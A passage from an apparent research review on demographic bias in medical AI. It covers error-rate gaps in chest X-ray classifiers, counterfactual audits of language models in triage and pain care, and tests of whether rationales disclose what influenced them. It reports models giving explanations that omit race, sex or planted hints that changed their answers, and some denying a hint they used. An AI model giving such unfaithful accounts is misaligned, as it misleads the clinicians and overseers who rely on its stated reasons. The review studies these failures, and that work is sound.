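Real models show a similar contrast between AUROC and error rates. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray classifiers, each using the same decision threshold for all patients. None had a statistically significant difference in AUROC between racial groups within the Boston or Stanford hospitals. But false-positive rates differed significantly by race for 107 classifiers in Boston and 54 at Stanford. Across all 117 classifiers, the median gap between the racial groups with the highest and lowest rates in Boston was 12 false positives per 100 X-rays without the finding, compared with 6 at Stanford.

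Groups with fewer false alarms often had more missed findings. Among Boston patients under 40, the classifiers raised false alarms on a median of 13 of every 100 X-rays without the finding for Hispanic patients and 28 for white patients. When the finding was present, they detected it in 50 of every 100 X-rays for Hispanic patients and 70 for white patients. This pattern suggests that the scores were lower overall for Hispanic patients.

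Yang's and Brown's teams looked for unfairness in error rates, which often differ by race. Kim's team looked mainly at AUROC, where race differences are hard to detect. Kim's team did report a race gap in AUROC, averaging 0.069 across nine networks. In the six networks where they tested subtracting race, the gap fell only from 0.071 to 0.070.

Part of that gap is probably noise. The gap is the AUROC of the best group minus that of the worst, and with a limited number of patients, some groups will score higher than others by luck even if the model works equally well for all of them. For four racial groups in the Boston collection, Lotfinia and colleagues calculated that chance alone would produce a median gap of 0.046, and they observed a gap of 0.060. Subtracting race could not have removed any part of the gap that came from chance.

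The false-positive gaps don't prove that the classifiers used race either. Lotfinia and colleagues found them even with an image network whose weights were random, so the gaps can arise without the network learning to recognise race. But random features can still carry racial information, and a disease classifier built on them could use it. Glocker, Jones and colleagues recovered race from an untrained network with AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.75 in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023), the journal version of their work on encoding.

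### Other causes of unequal error

One group may have more disease than the other. Suppose that 30% of group A and 10% of group B have a condition, and a model diagnoses everyone correctly. A patient with a positive result is then more likely to come from A than one with a negative result. Predicting the group from the diagnosis alone would give an AUROC of 0.60, even though the model detects only disease. A good model will therefore always encode some information about group when disease rates differ.

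*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) shows that if developers remove all such information, the model must flag the same share of patients in both groups. The two groups' overall error rates must then add up to at least the difference in disease rates, which is 20 percentage points here. If the model flags 20% of each group, for example, it misses at least 10 sick people per 100 in A and wrongly flags at least 10 healthy people per 100 in B.

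In an experiment on a standard dataset of Dutch records, removing group information widened the gap in error rates from 0.05 to 0.31 and cut the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.71. Parikh and colleagues suspect that similar methods that improved fairness in earlier studies had not fully removed the information. One of these methods kept its fairness best at new hospitals in Yang's study.

A less drastic approach is to make the representations match across groups only among patients with the same diagnosis. This allows for different disease rates and gives the groups equal error rates. But if one group tends to have more severe disease, the matching can also erase that difference from the representations.

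The mix of patients in the test data can also create a gap in error rates. Glocker and colleagues found that their Stanford network wrongly labeled 23% of Black patients' abnormal X-rays "no finding", compared with 20% for white patients. A network trained in Boston had the same 23% error rate for Black patients at Stanford, which suggests that the patients in the test set mattered more than what each network had learned. When the team resampled the test data to even out age and disease rates, the Stanford network's error rate for Black patients fell to 20%.

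After resampling, the network still detected effusion less often in Black patients (72% of cases) than in white patients (78%). The team found no strong evidence that the network used race, but they caution that their methods could miss a weak effect. Sutariya and Petersen write that such disparities tend to disappear after researchers control for age, sex and disease. The effusion result is an exception. Lotfinia's team also still found race differences in false-positive rates for 88 of 117 classifiers when they compared patients of similar age, at the same hospital, with X-rays taken from the same direction.

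Errors in the labels are harder to correct, because resampling can't fix them and experts would have to review the images again. Doctors may miss a disease more often in one group, and software that extracts labels from radiology reports will copy their mistakes. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) simulated such errors in the labels of one subgroup of mammograms. The model's performance on the subgroups depended notably on whether the data used to set its decision threshold had correct labels. Wrong labels can also hide a real shortcut. If doctors often miss a disease in Black patients, a model that recognises race and lowers those patients' scores will look accurate against those doctors' labels.

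Differences in the images themselves can also produce a performance gap between groups. Brown and colleagues list poorer data for some groups as one possible cause, and differences in treatment can also be visible in the images. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) attributes a known performance gap between women and men on chest X-rays to classifiers using chest drains, which are not equally common in the two sexes, to detect pneumothorax. This shortcut can produce a sex gap even if the classifier does not recognise the patient's sex.

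### Changing the patient in the image

The most direct way to test whether a model uses a patient's sex or age to predict disease would be to change only that attribute in the X-ray. Ibrahim and colleagues approximated this with an image generator. They produced 16 versions of each X-ray, covering both sexes at eight ages from 20 to 90, and counted how often the effusion classifier's decision changed.

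An ordinary classifier, trained at Stanford and tested in Boston, changed its decision for 14.3% of the generated versions. For the classifiers that the team had deliberately biased most heavily, the rate was 15.8% for sex and 17.4% for age, so the added bias made little difference to an already high rate. The ordinary classifier may have relied on age or sex, or the generator may have altered other parts of the image. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the test depends on how realistic the generated images are.

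A control helps separate these possibilities. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) describes a similar test of whether a classifier relies on the direction from which an X-ray was taken. The test compares the classifier's predictions on the original image, a version generated as if taken from the other direction, and a control image with a random change made without the generator. It revealed that the classifier relied on direction, which ordinary accuracy measures had missed.

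### When is there a shortcut to disclose?

A rationale can reveal a demographic shortcut only if the model uses one. A model uses such a shortcut only if the patient's race, sex or age changes its score or answer without a sound clinical reason, while the medical evidence stays the same. If a model encodes sex but its answer doesn't depend on it, a rationale that leaves sex out is faithful. A faithful rationale from a model that detects pneumothorax by finding a chest drain would mention the drain, even if the reader was worried that the model used the patient's sex.

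Clinical justification is hardest to judge for age, which is a real risk factor for many diseases. Brown and colleagues therefore count an effect of age as a shortcut only if it worsens fairness without considerably improving performance. Two hospitals applying this standard could reach different conclusions about the same model. In either case, a faithful rationale should include the influence of age on the answer, so that a doctor can decide whether that influence was appropriate.

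A rationale explains a single prediction, so researchers must also know whether demographic information influenced that prediction. ShorT detects a pattern across many networks, and Kim's method gives an average over many patients. Neither identifies the patients whose diagnoses would have been different without that influence. If a model slightly raises the scores of all its female patients, only those near the threshold will get a different diagnosis. To check a rationale for one patient, researchers have to change that patient's demographic details and run the model again. For an X-ray, they need an image generator they can trust, but for a written case history, changing a few words is often enough.

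## Do language models change clinical answers when only race or sex changes?

A counterfactual audit is a test that changes only a patient's demographic details. Researchers have run such audits on about two million language-model answers in emergency and pain care. They reported large effects of race or sex in some audits and none in others. The results differ partly because models often change their answers even when nothing about the patient has changed.

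### How a counterfactual audit works

To test whether a patient's gender changes a model's answer, Young and Matthews (2026) built pairs of cases in *EQUITRIAGE* from emergency records at a Boston hospital. Each case listed a first name, age, gender, main complaint, vital signs, history and medications. Models rated each patient on the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level scale that US emergency departments use for triage, from 1 (needs life-saving treatment at once) to 5 (not urgent). The second version of each case had the opposite gender and a new first name typical of the same race. Young and Matthews left 22 cases unpaired, including pregnancy and prostate complaints, because the swap made no medical sense, leaving 9,346 pairs.

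A careless edit to a patient's race or sex can change other details too. Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, added a sentence stating race and sex to 150 medical exam questions, and 20.3% of six models' answers changed. But the sentence also gave the patient's age as 45 wherever the question didn't open with an age, even in a case about a newborn.

Auditors also have to choose whether to state the patient's race and sex ("a 38-year-old Black woman") or imply them with a pronoun or a name. Stating them is unambiguous, but developers train models to respond carefully to such words, so the model may give a more guarded answer than it would for a real record. Names are closer to what a record contains, though they also hint at age, class and region.

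In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) used names to cue patients' identity. Google's Gemma 3 12B appeared to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than white men's, but the size of the difference depended on which of two white men's names was used for comparison. On a scale from 0 to 10, other patients' ratings were 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker's but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh's. If the team had used only Greg Baker, it might have reported a racial difference that was actually due to that particular name.

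Next, auditors need a noise floor, the share of answers that change when they run the same input again. Language models generate text partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness, but some answers vary even when it is set to zero. The floor also depends on the decision. According to the pain audit, Bellibatlu and colleagues reran identical prompts and found that one model's decision about escalating a patient to intensive care changed 2.2% of the time, while its decision about caution with controlled drugs changed 17.9% of the time.

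An invented example shows how noise affects the flip rate, the share of pairs in which the answer changes. Suppose a model puts the male version of a borderline case at level 2 in 90% of runs and at the less urgent level 3 in 10%. Two runs of that version will disagree 18% of the time (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9). Now suppose the model puts the female version at level 3 in 20% of runs. If auditors compare one male run with one female run, the answers will differ 26% of the time. Only the woman gets the less urgent level in 18% of pairs, and only the man does in 8%.

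Most of that 26% is noise. Random flips are equally likely in either direction, so subtracting 8 from 18 cancels them and leaves 10 percentage points, which is how much more often the model puts the woman at level 3. But subtraction can also hide real effects. If a model rates women as more urgent in some kinds of cases and less urgent in others, the two effects may cancel, and only a flip rate above the noise floor would reveal them.

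The last step is to correct for the number of comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, about 50 of every 1,000 comparisons will look significant if no real difference exists. The Holm method limits the chance of even one false alarm within a set of comparisons. Controlling the false discovery rate instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences auditors report.

### Evidence from emergency triage

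In a 2025 audit in *Nature Medicine*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, half of them real, in 32 demographic versions each. They collected more than 1.7 million answers about triage, tests, treatment and mental health. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They also recommended advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes. These differences appeared in all nine models and remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported them.

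This is good evidence that demographic labels influence recommendations. But with so many answers, even a very small difference can be statistically significant. The labels in the first group also led to more intervention, although an unnecessary procedure or psychiatric assessment can be harmful.

*EQUITRIAGE* (May 2026) gives more detail about sex. Young and Matthews tested five models from Google, NVIDIA, DeepSeek, Mistral AI and OpenAI with four prompts, in 374,275 evaluations. With the ordinary prompt, the flip rate ranged from 9.9% to 43.8%. They also counted undertriage, here meaning that one version of a patient got a less urgent level than the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 undertriaged the female version 2.15 times as often as the male version.

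If the flip rate is F and the female-to-male ratio is r, the woman gets the less urgent level in F × r/(1 + r) of pairs and the man in F/(1 + r). The table applies these formulas to the published figures, with all numbers per 100 pairs.

| Model | Flips | Woman less urgent | Man less urgent | Flips, step-by-step prompt | Flips, details hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0 | 8.2 | 3.8 | 57.5 | 11.9 |
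| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 11.6 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9 | 5.2 | 4.7 | 46.9 | 4.8 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7 | 6.1 | 6.6 | 46.9 | 13.5 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8 | 21.0 | 22.8 | 63.9 | 63.5 |

DeepSeek's flips went against women more often than men, by a net 4.4 per 100 pairs, and Gemini's did so by 1.7. Nemotron flipped far more often than either, but slightly more of its flips went against men. For GPT-4.1-Nano and Mistral, the imbalance was small enough to be due to chance.

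The effect was much stronger in some cases than in others. For chest pain, DeepSeek undertriaged the woman in 91 pairs and the man in 10. Gemini's ratio was 4.83 for chest pain, and it also rose with age, from 0.91 in patients aged 18 to 44 to 2.13 in those aged 65 and over.

The standard fairness check of comparing outcomes for women and men would not have revealed that DeepSeek used the patient's sex. At each level the model assigned, the share of women whom the hospital later admitted was within 1.3 percentage points of the share of men.

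### What happened when the model couldn't see the patient's sex

One of the four prompts removed the patient's name, age and gender and changed the pronouns to "they". Young and Matthews present it as a way to reduce bias, but it can also give a rough estimate of how often answers change at random. Without those details, the two versions of a case should be practically identical, so most of the remaining differences in answers must be random. The team measured this randomness directly only for Gemini, where 2 of 499 answers (0.4%) changed on a second run, and used a different online service for that check than for the main test.

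Gemini's flip rate fell from 11.7% to 0.5% with the patient's details hidden, so nearly all of its flips were a response to those details. GPT-4.1-Nano's flip rate fell by about half. DeepSeek's hardly changed, which suggests that most of its flips were noise. But DeepSeek's ratio fell from 2.15 to 1.00, so the details clearly affected which way its answers went, even though its flip rate didn't show this.

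For Nemotron, the flip rate rose from 43.8% to 63.5%. Its answers change so often between nearly identical cases that the 43.8% should not be read as a measure of sex bias. The comparison is imperfect for all five models, because a case without an age gives the model less information, which may make its answers less stable.

Further tests on DeepSeek separated the effect of the name from the effect of gender. Changing only the gender gave a ratio of 1.57, while replacing the name with another of the same gender and race gave 1.02. The name change still flipped 9.9% of answers, which is more evidence that DeepSeek's flip rate is mostly instability.

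When Young and Matthews removed name and gender but kept age, the ratio was 1.25, and they conclude that age accounts for part of the bias. However, they compared these stripped cases with the originals, which still stated the patient's gender, whereas when they also hid age, they compared two stripped cases with each other. The gender in the originals may therefore explain the 1.25 better than age does.

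### Step-by-step reasoning

In another prompt, Young and Matthews told the models to consider the complaint, the vital signs and the likely need for tests and treatment before choosing a level. They expected this to reduce flips, but the flip rate rose in four of the five models. The exception, Gemini, put 93% of patients at level 1, which left little room for flips. All five models also agreed less with the levels the hospital's nurses had assigned.

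Young and Matthews conclude that step-by-step reasoning makes models more sensitive to gender. They did not rerun identical cases with the step-by-step prompt, so much of the increase could be noise. For DeepSeek, the direction of the flips supports their conclusion. Its ratio fell to 1.35, but there were enough additional flips that the net difference grew from 4.4 to 8.6 women per 100 pairs. For Mistral, the flip rate more than tripled while the net difference stayed below 1 per 100.

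A fourth prompt, which told the models not to let demographics influence their judgement, also had mixed effects. It lowered Gemini's ratio from 1.34 to 1.10 but raised the flip rate from 12.7% to 34.3% for Mistral and from 9.9% to 38.1% for GPT-4.1-Nano.

### Evidence from pain treatment

In November 2026, Young and Matthews reported a very different result for pain. They wrote each case in eight versions, one for each combination of four races and two sexes, and compared the other seven with the white man. The models rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and answered whether they would give an opioid. The cases in a pilot had included the patient's own pain rating, but two of the four models copied it every time, so the team replaced it with descriptions of behaviour, such as pacing the room.

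A first study tested four models on six cases and found no difference that remained significant after statistical correction. A larger study tested 17 models under various settings, such as reasoning switched on or off, for a total of 24 configurations. It tested every configuration on the same six cases, and 17 of the configurations on another 50 cases that a clinician had written for an earlier dataset, Q-Pain.

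The larger study made 1,386 comparisons between patients. None was statistically significant after controlling the false discovery rate across the whole study. Six were significant after Holm correction within a single configuration, and all six favoured Black patients. In one, a DeepSeek model with reasoning switched on offered Black men an opioid about 10 percentage points more often than white men. Changing the patient's identity typically changed the answer only about half a percentage point more often than rerunning the same prompt did.

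The team tested whether each difference in pain ratings was reliably smaller than a chosen limit, which allows a stronger conclusion than "no significant difference". All 574 differences were reliably within one point on the scale, and 237 of the 238 from the Q-Pain cases were reliably within a quarter of a point. But the case accounted for at least 79% of the variation in each model's Q-Pain ratings, which left limited room for the patient's identity to matter. In the first study, Llama 3.2 3B gave each case a single fixed rating, so its lack of bias on that measure is uninformative.

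The opioid results are much less precise. The first study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. In one group of emergency patients that Young and Matthews describe, doctors gave opioids to 45% of women and 56% of men with similar pain, a difference of 11 points. The first study could therefore have missed a disparity as large as the doctors'.

In the Q-Pain cases, 229 of the 238 differences in how often models offered an opioid were reliably within 10 percentage points, but only 170 were reliably within 5. For high doses, only 118 were within 5. Nine of the 17 configurations offered the white man an opioid at least 95% of the time, so they could hardly offer one more often to anyone else. The reference answer was to offer a low dose in all 50 cases, so the audit could not test whether race or sex changes a model's answer when a doctor should withhold the drug.

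Results differ across studies of pain. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and reported that one, Qwen, suggested that women needed less pain medication. An earlier independent study of GPT-4 and Gemini, which Young and Matthews cite, found that race and sex did not influence pain ratings or opioid recommendations in 40 real cases.

### Why do the audits disagree?

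The triage and pain results conflict less than they appear to. The net difference in triage was 4.4 percentage points for DeepSeek and 1.7 for Gemini, and most of the pain audit's opioid comparisons could not rule out effects that small. *EQUITRIAGE* could detect them because it had 9,346 pairs, while the pain audit had at most 56 different cases.

The results also depend on the task. The strongest triage effect was in chest pain, and none of the six cases that Young and Matthews wrote for the pain audit involved chest pain. Triage also requires a choice between neighbouring levels, so a small influence can change the answer in a borderline case.

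The age of the models doesn't explain the difference between these two audits, since the triage audit found an effect in Gemini-3-Flash, while the pain audit found none that survived correction in the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. Age may matter over a longer period, because the team that created Q-Pain found racial and sex differences in GPT-2 and GPT-3, which are much older. Most of the commercial models in both audits were the smaller, cheaper versions their developers offer, so neither audit provides much evidence about the most capable models.

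The pain audit's small shift towards higher ratings for Black patients appeared more often with explicit race labels (15 of 17 configurations) than with names (12 of 17). Young and Matthews suggest that training may make models especially careful when a case states a patient's race, but they did not test this.

Models may also react to the added words themselves. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models that hospitals can run on their own computers. The team took 352 children's emergency cases and added one fact at a time, such as the child's race or whether the family needed an interpreter. The prompt told the models to ignore such facts. Seven of the ten models gave the same answers in five repeated runs, so random variation cannot explain why their answers changed when a fact was added.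 The team excluded one model that gave the same answer in all five runs for fewer than 4% of cases.

In Qwen2.5-7B, one of the stable models, adding "White" changed 15.9% of answers and adding "Non-Hispanic Black" changed 19.0%. Most of the second effect may therefore come from adding any label at all, rather than from sensitivity to Black patients' race. A noise floor from repeated runs cannot detect the effect of adding a label, so auditors also need to make a harmless edit, such as swapping one name for another from the same group, or compare the labelled versions directly.

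The patient's language had a clearer effect. When Aljohani and colleagues added that the patient spoke English, Qwen2.5-7B rated 14.2% of cases less urgent and 4.8% more urgent. When they added that the patient needed an interpreter, it rated 8.8% less urgent and 17.0% more urgent. After the team trained the same model further on triage cases, race and language facts changed fewer than 5% of its answers on average. Larger models did not reliably give steadier answers. GPT-OSS-120B, the largest of the ten, changed more than half of its answers.

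Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, asked four models for the five likeliest diagnoses in 50 cases, each written once with a male patient and once with a female patient. They ran every version ten times and combined the results into one list per sex. At a medium temperature, the male and female lists differed by at least one diagnosis in 58% to 78% of cases, depending on the model. This is the most striking figure about diagnosis, but randomness in the models' answers probably inflates it.

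This is a strict test, because one different diagnosis out of five counts as a mismatch. Two sets of ten runs on the same patient could produce different lists, and the comparison between sexes includes that variation. Tsintsiper and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the shared diagnoses by the distinct diagnoses across the two lists. Lists that differ in one diagnosis share four out of six, for a score of 0.67. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini scored 0.76 at the lowest temperature and 0.50 at the highest, so much of the disagreement at high temperature comes from randomness. Some of the difference at low temperature may be due to sex, but measuring how much would require comparing two lists for the same sex.

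The same study shows that the models associate certain specialties with one sex. When Tsintsiper and colleagues left out the patient's sex and forced the models to guess it, all four labelled every heart patient male and every psychiatric patient female. When the models could abstain, GPT-4o mini always did, and the others did so in 58% to 84% of cases at the medium temperature. These guesses do not show that the association affects diagnosis.

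In these audits, some models use a patient's sex in some triage decisions, and in the clearest case the net effect is a few patients in every hundred. Evidence that labels such as race also influence recommendations comes mainly from Omar's audit. Any effect of race or sex on pain ratings is very small in the models that Young and Matthews tested, but the question remains open for opioids.

### When a changed answer is justified

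A flip beyond the noise floor shows that the model used the patient's sex or race, but not that it was wrong to do so. The anaemia thresholds, for example, differ for men and women, so the correct answer can differ too. Abdominal pain in a young woman can be a sign of an ectopic pregnancy, so a model may have good reason to rate her as more urgent than a man of the same age. In *EQUITRIAGE*, however, DeepSeek undertriaged the woman 2.41 times as often as the man for abdominal pain, which the risk of ectopic pregnancy cannot explain.

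Auditors therefore need to decide in advance which changes would be reasonable. Tsintsiper's team wrote cases in which clinical guidelines indicate that the patient's sex should not affect the initial diagnosis. Aljohani and colleagues count race, language and insurance as irrelevant unless they affect how ill the patient is or how much of the medical history is available. Needing an interpreter, for example, could limit the available history. They treat a recent hospital stay or arrival by ambulance as possibly relevant, and leave those facts out of their overall measure of bias. One of the six cases in the pain audit was a sickle cell crisis, which is more common among Black Americans. Young and Matthews therefore repeated the first study's analysis without that case, and reached the same conclusions.

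A model can also pass an audit by ignoring all new information. To check for this, Aljohani and colleagues added facts that should make a case more urgent. Their retrained model rated every case as more urgent when they added that the child was having a seizure, and 89.8% of cases as more urgent when they added severe pain. Ignoring all new information therefore doesn't explain why its ratings stayed steady when they added race.

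Even an unjustified flip doesn't show which answer was wrong. The model may have underestimated the woman's illness or overestimated the man's, and only an independent clinical judgement or the patient's later outcome can help decide. A single flip is also weak evidence about a single patient, because it may be random. Anyone who wants to fault a rationale for leaving out the patient's sex should first run both versions of the case several times to confirm that sex affected the answer. The pain audit collected a short explanation with every answer, but Young and Matthews did not analyse them.

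## How can one test whether a rationale leaves out a cause?

A counterfactual audit can show that a factor such as a patient's sex changed a model's answers, but not whether the model's rationales disclosed this. Researchers developed most tests of disclosure on quiz questions, job applications and loans, where the facts of a case are easier to change than in medicine.

### Planted hints

Turpin and colleagues established the basic test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They changed prompts by adding material that favoured a particular answer. The models shifted towards that answer, but their step-by-step explanations didn't mention the added material.

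One of the tasks Turpin's team used was about social bias. According to Matton and colleagues, each question was deliberately ambiguous and asked the model to choose between two people from different social groups. Turpin's team added weak evidence about what each person was doing or saying, which the model could cite as an acceptable reason for its choice. The model's explanations often used this evidence to justify a stereotyped choice without mentioning the stereotyped group.

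Later teams turned the idea into a standard test. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then repeat it with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, they check whether its rationale mentions the professor. In other versions, the hint is in a line of code or a row of black squares beside one option.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues ran such tests on reasoning models, which are trained to write out long working before they answer. They concluded that this working is useful for monitoring a model but not sufficient on its own. According to Karvonen's post *Race and Gender Bias as an Example of Unfaithful Chain of Thought*, models in hint studies often mention the hint in only about 20% to 40% of the cases where it changed their answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes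 reasoning models that used a hint but denied seeing one.

A hint is an imperfect stand-in for a patient's race, because developers have trained models to be careful about race and sex, while little discourages them from mentioning a professor. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful traces on ordinary test questions without hints. For instance, a model gave the same answer to two contradictory questions and argued for it differently each time.

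### Comparing influence with citation

Matton and colleagues designed a test that doesn't require a hint. They treat a question as a set of concepts, such as the candidates' ages, skills and genders, and measure how much each concept influences the answer and how often explanations mention that concept.

To measure influence, they change one concept and compare the model's answers before and after. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of answers have the same distribution and grows as they move apart. P(y) below is the share of runs in which the model gives answer y to the changed question, and Q(y) is its share for the original:

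causal effect = average over the concept's alternative values of Σ P(y) × ln(P(y) / Q(y))

citation rate = average over all the concept's values of the share of explanations that cite it as an influence

faithfulness = Pearson correlation between causal effects and citation rates, across the concepts in a question

In the nursing example, GPT-3.5 chose the 54-year-old in 26% of runs, and in 70% after the researchers swapped the candidates' genders. Computed directly from those percentages, the causal effect of gender is 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42, while the citation rate for gender is zero.

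For the full test, GPT-4o listed the concepts in each question, wrote the altered versions and judged which concepts the explanations cited. The team collected 50 responses to each version of 30 social-bias questions and 30 medical exam questions from the MedQA dataset. They pooled information across related concepts because 50 responses alone would give unstable estimates. A score of 1 means citation rises exactly in line with influence. The table gives the average score for each dataset, with 90% credible intervals.

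| Model | Social-bias questions | Medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the models. A model can also score well when its explanations omit the influence that matters most to disclose. One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale, and asks which of them is incompetent. For GPT-3.5, the men's tasks had an effect of 0.37 and their wealth 0.28. Its explanations cited the tasks every time and wealth only 2% of the time, but the model still scored 0.72 because the most influential concept was also the most cited.

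GPT-4o scored −0.34 on the same question. Its explanations always cited the tasks, which had almost no effect, and never cited wealth, which had an effect of 0.64. It nearly always declined to choose either man, explaining that the question was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the men's wealth, it often chose the man who had asked for help, although the question was no less ambiguous. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training makes the model refuse when a question mentions social identity, and that its explanations leave this out.

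On the medical questions, demographic details had little effect on the two GPT models' answers, and the models' explanations seldom cited these details, so the omissions were faithful. However, the result covers only 30 exam questions, and the team tested removing details rather than changing a patient from one group to another.

In the clearest medical omission, Claude's explanations left out a clinical fact. The question described a 19-year-old woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer (0.32), but the explanations never cited it. They always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07. An explanation may therefore omit a fact that strongly influenced the answer and cite one that had little influence.

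### Testing one factor at a time

A single correlation can hide the omission of one important factor, so an auditor who is worried about race or sex needs a test for that factor alone. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, provide one for yes-or-no decisions. They write two versions of each case that differ in one factor and look at the flipped pairs, in which the model decides differently. They call the factor an unverbalised bias if it meets two conditions:

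- The flips favour one version significantly more often than the other.
- The model cites the factor as a reason in at most 30% of flipped pairs.

"Bias" here means any systematic shift in decisions, whether or not it is unfair.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose auditors give a model 1,000 pairs of cases that differ only in the patient's sex. It recommends a scan for only the man in 60 pairs and for only the woman in 30, and treats both alike in the other 910. McNemar's test ignores the 910 pairs and checks whether the two kinds of flip are more unequal than chance would explain:

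(60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 900 / 90 = 10

If sex had no effect, a statistic this large would occur about 1.6 times in 1,000. The effect is (60 − 30) / 1,000, or 3 percentage points. If the rationales cite sex in 9 of the 90 flipped pairs, the citation rate is 10%, well under the limit, and sex counts as an unverbalised bias.

That holds if the auditors tested only sex. Arcuschin's team tested roughly 30 to 190 factors per model and divided the usual 5% threshold by the number of factors. The example would just pass with 30 factors, where the threshold would be about 0.0017, but would fail with 100, where it would be 0.0005.

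The 10% citation rate may also understate how often the rationales disclosed the influence of sex. Up to 60 of the 90 flips could be random, 30 each way, and a faithful rationale would not cite sex for those. If 60 were random and all nine citations fell among the other 30, the rationales cited sex in 30% of the flips it caused. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released a filtering method that makes tests of this general kind less sensitive to cases dominated by noise.

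### Results for jobs, loans and university places

Arcuschin and colleagues automated the search for factors. One language model read 30 sample cases and proposed factors that might sway a decision, without seeing any decisions. Other models wrote the paired versions, removed pairs that differed in more than the intended factor, and judged whether each rationale cited that factor. The team tested seven models as recruiters, loan officers and admissions officers. The loan and university applications were synthetic.

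| Task | Cases | Models with an unverbalised sex bias | Size (points) | Models with an unverbalised race bias | Size (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 1,336 | 5 of 7 | 2.8–5.1 | 5 of 7 | 2.7–5.1 |
| Loans | 2,500 | 5 of 7 | 1.5–2.8 | 2 of 7 | 2.0–6.0 |
| Admissions | 1,500 | 3 of 7 | 2.6–6.0 | 4 of 7 | 2.6–5.8 |

All of these sex effects favoured women, and every race effect favoured the minority group. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for discrimination, but they have no direct evidence for this. The effects may not run in the same direction in medicine. In *EQUITRIAGE*, for instance, DeepSeek more often gave the woman the less urgent level.

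Claude Sonnet 4 showed the largest race effect, approving loans 6 percentage points more often for minority applicants. In one pair of applications, a janitor with a credit score of 567 reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, the model rejected him, and its rationale was that the income was exceptionally high for a janitor and might indicate fraud. When the application described him as African American, the model approved the loan, and its rationale treated the same income as a strength. Neither rationale included his ethnicity as a reason.

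Chance can't explain the overall result, though it could explain a flip in any one pair. The published effect size and p-value imply roughly 150 flips among 1,490 pairs, about 120 in favour of the minority applicant and 30 against. At least 90 flips are therefore hard to attribute to chance, yet the model cited ethnicity in only 1.7% of flipped cases.

Other results are weaker. Of the 52 unverbalised biases the team reports, including some for formal writing and fluent English, 17 have a 95% confidence interval that includes zero. This is partly because the team computed the intervals as if the two versions came from separate groups of applicants, which makes the intervals wider than they need to be for paired data.

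To check the test against known answers, the team instructed one model to apply a bias secretly in 40 set-ups and openly in another 40. The test detected 34 of the secret biases and correctly excluded all 40 open ones.

### How often do models cite what influences them?

Arcuschin and colleagues report that QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, verbalised 96 of the 99 factors that significantly affected its loan decisions, and that a model built on the same base without that reasoning training verbalised 104 of 107. The team's own breakdown of the QwQ run doesn't support the QwQ figure. The 99 were all the factors that entered the test. The team dropped 71 of them because the model cited them too often, 25 did not reach significance, and three were the unverbalised biases. The team had already set aside 53 other factors, which the model often cited in its decisions on unaltered applications, without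 testing whether they had any effect. The share of real influences that the model disclosed is therefore unknown.

Some strong influences did appear in the rationales. In hiring, moving an applicant's address from a distant country to the employer's city raised acceptance by 20 points, and the rationales cited location in every flipped case. In a follow-up hiring test, good English raised acceptance by 21.5 points, and the model cited it in 79% of responses. In loan decisions, Gemma 3 12B also favoured fluent applications, by 3.5 points, but it cited language in only 1% of flipped cases. The same factor can therefore appear often in rationales for one task and almost never in those for another, and a recruiter has an obvious reason to mention language skills that a loan officer lacks.

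Models also differ in how often they mention demographics. Grok 4.1 Fast referred to one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1, but it sometimes mentioned an applicant's background and called it irrelevant. The formal definition in *Biases in the Blind Spot* counts a factor as verbalised even if the model dismisses it. The test would therefore miss a model that is swayed by race but denies it, even though that model's rationale is more misleading than one that never mentions race.

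Training a model to reason at length may not make it more likely to disclose the influence of demographic factors. Arcuschin and colleagues cite a study by Chua and Evans in which reasoning models acknowledged planted cues 59% of the time, compared with 7% for other models. But on loan decisions, QwQ-32B and its counterpart without reasoning training each had three biases that they did not state. This is only one pair of models, but it suggests that acknowledging planted cues is poor evidence that a model will disclose the influence of race.

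### When the decision needs no written working

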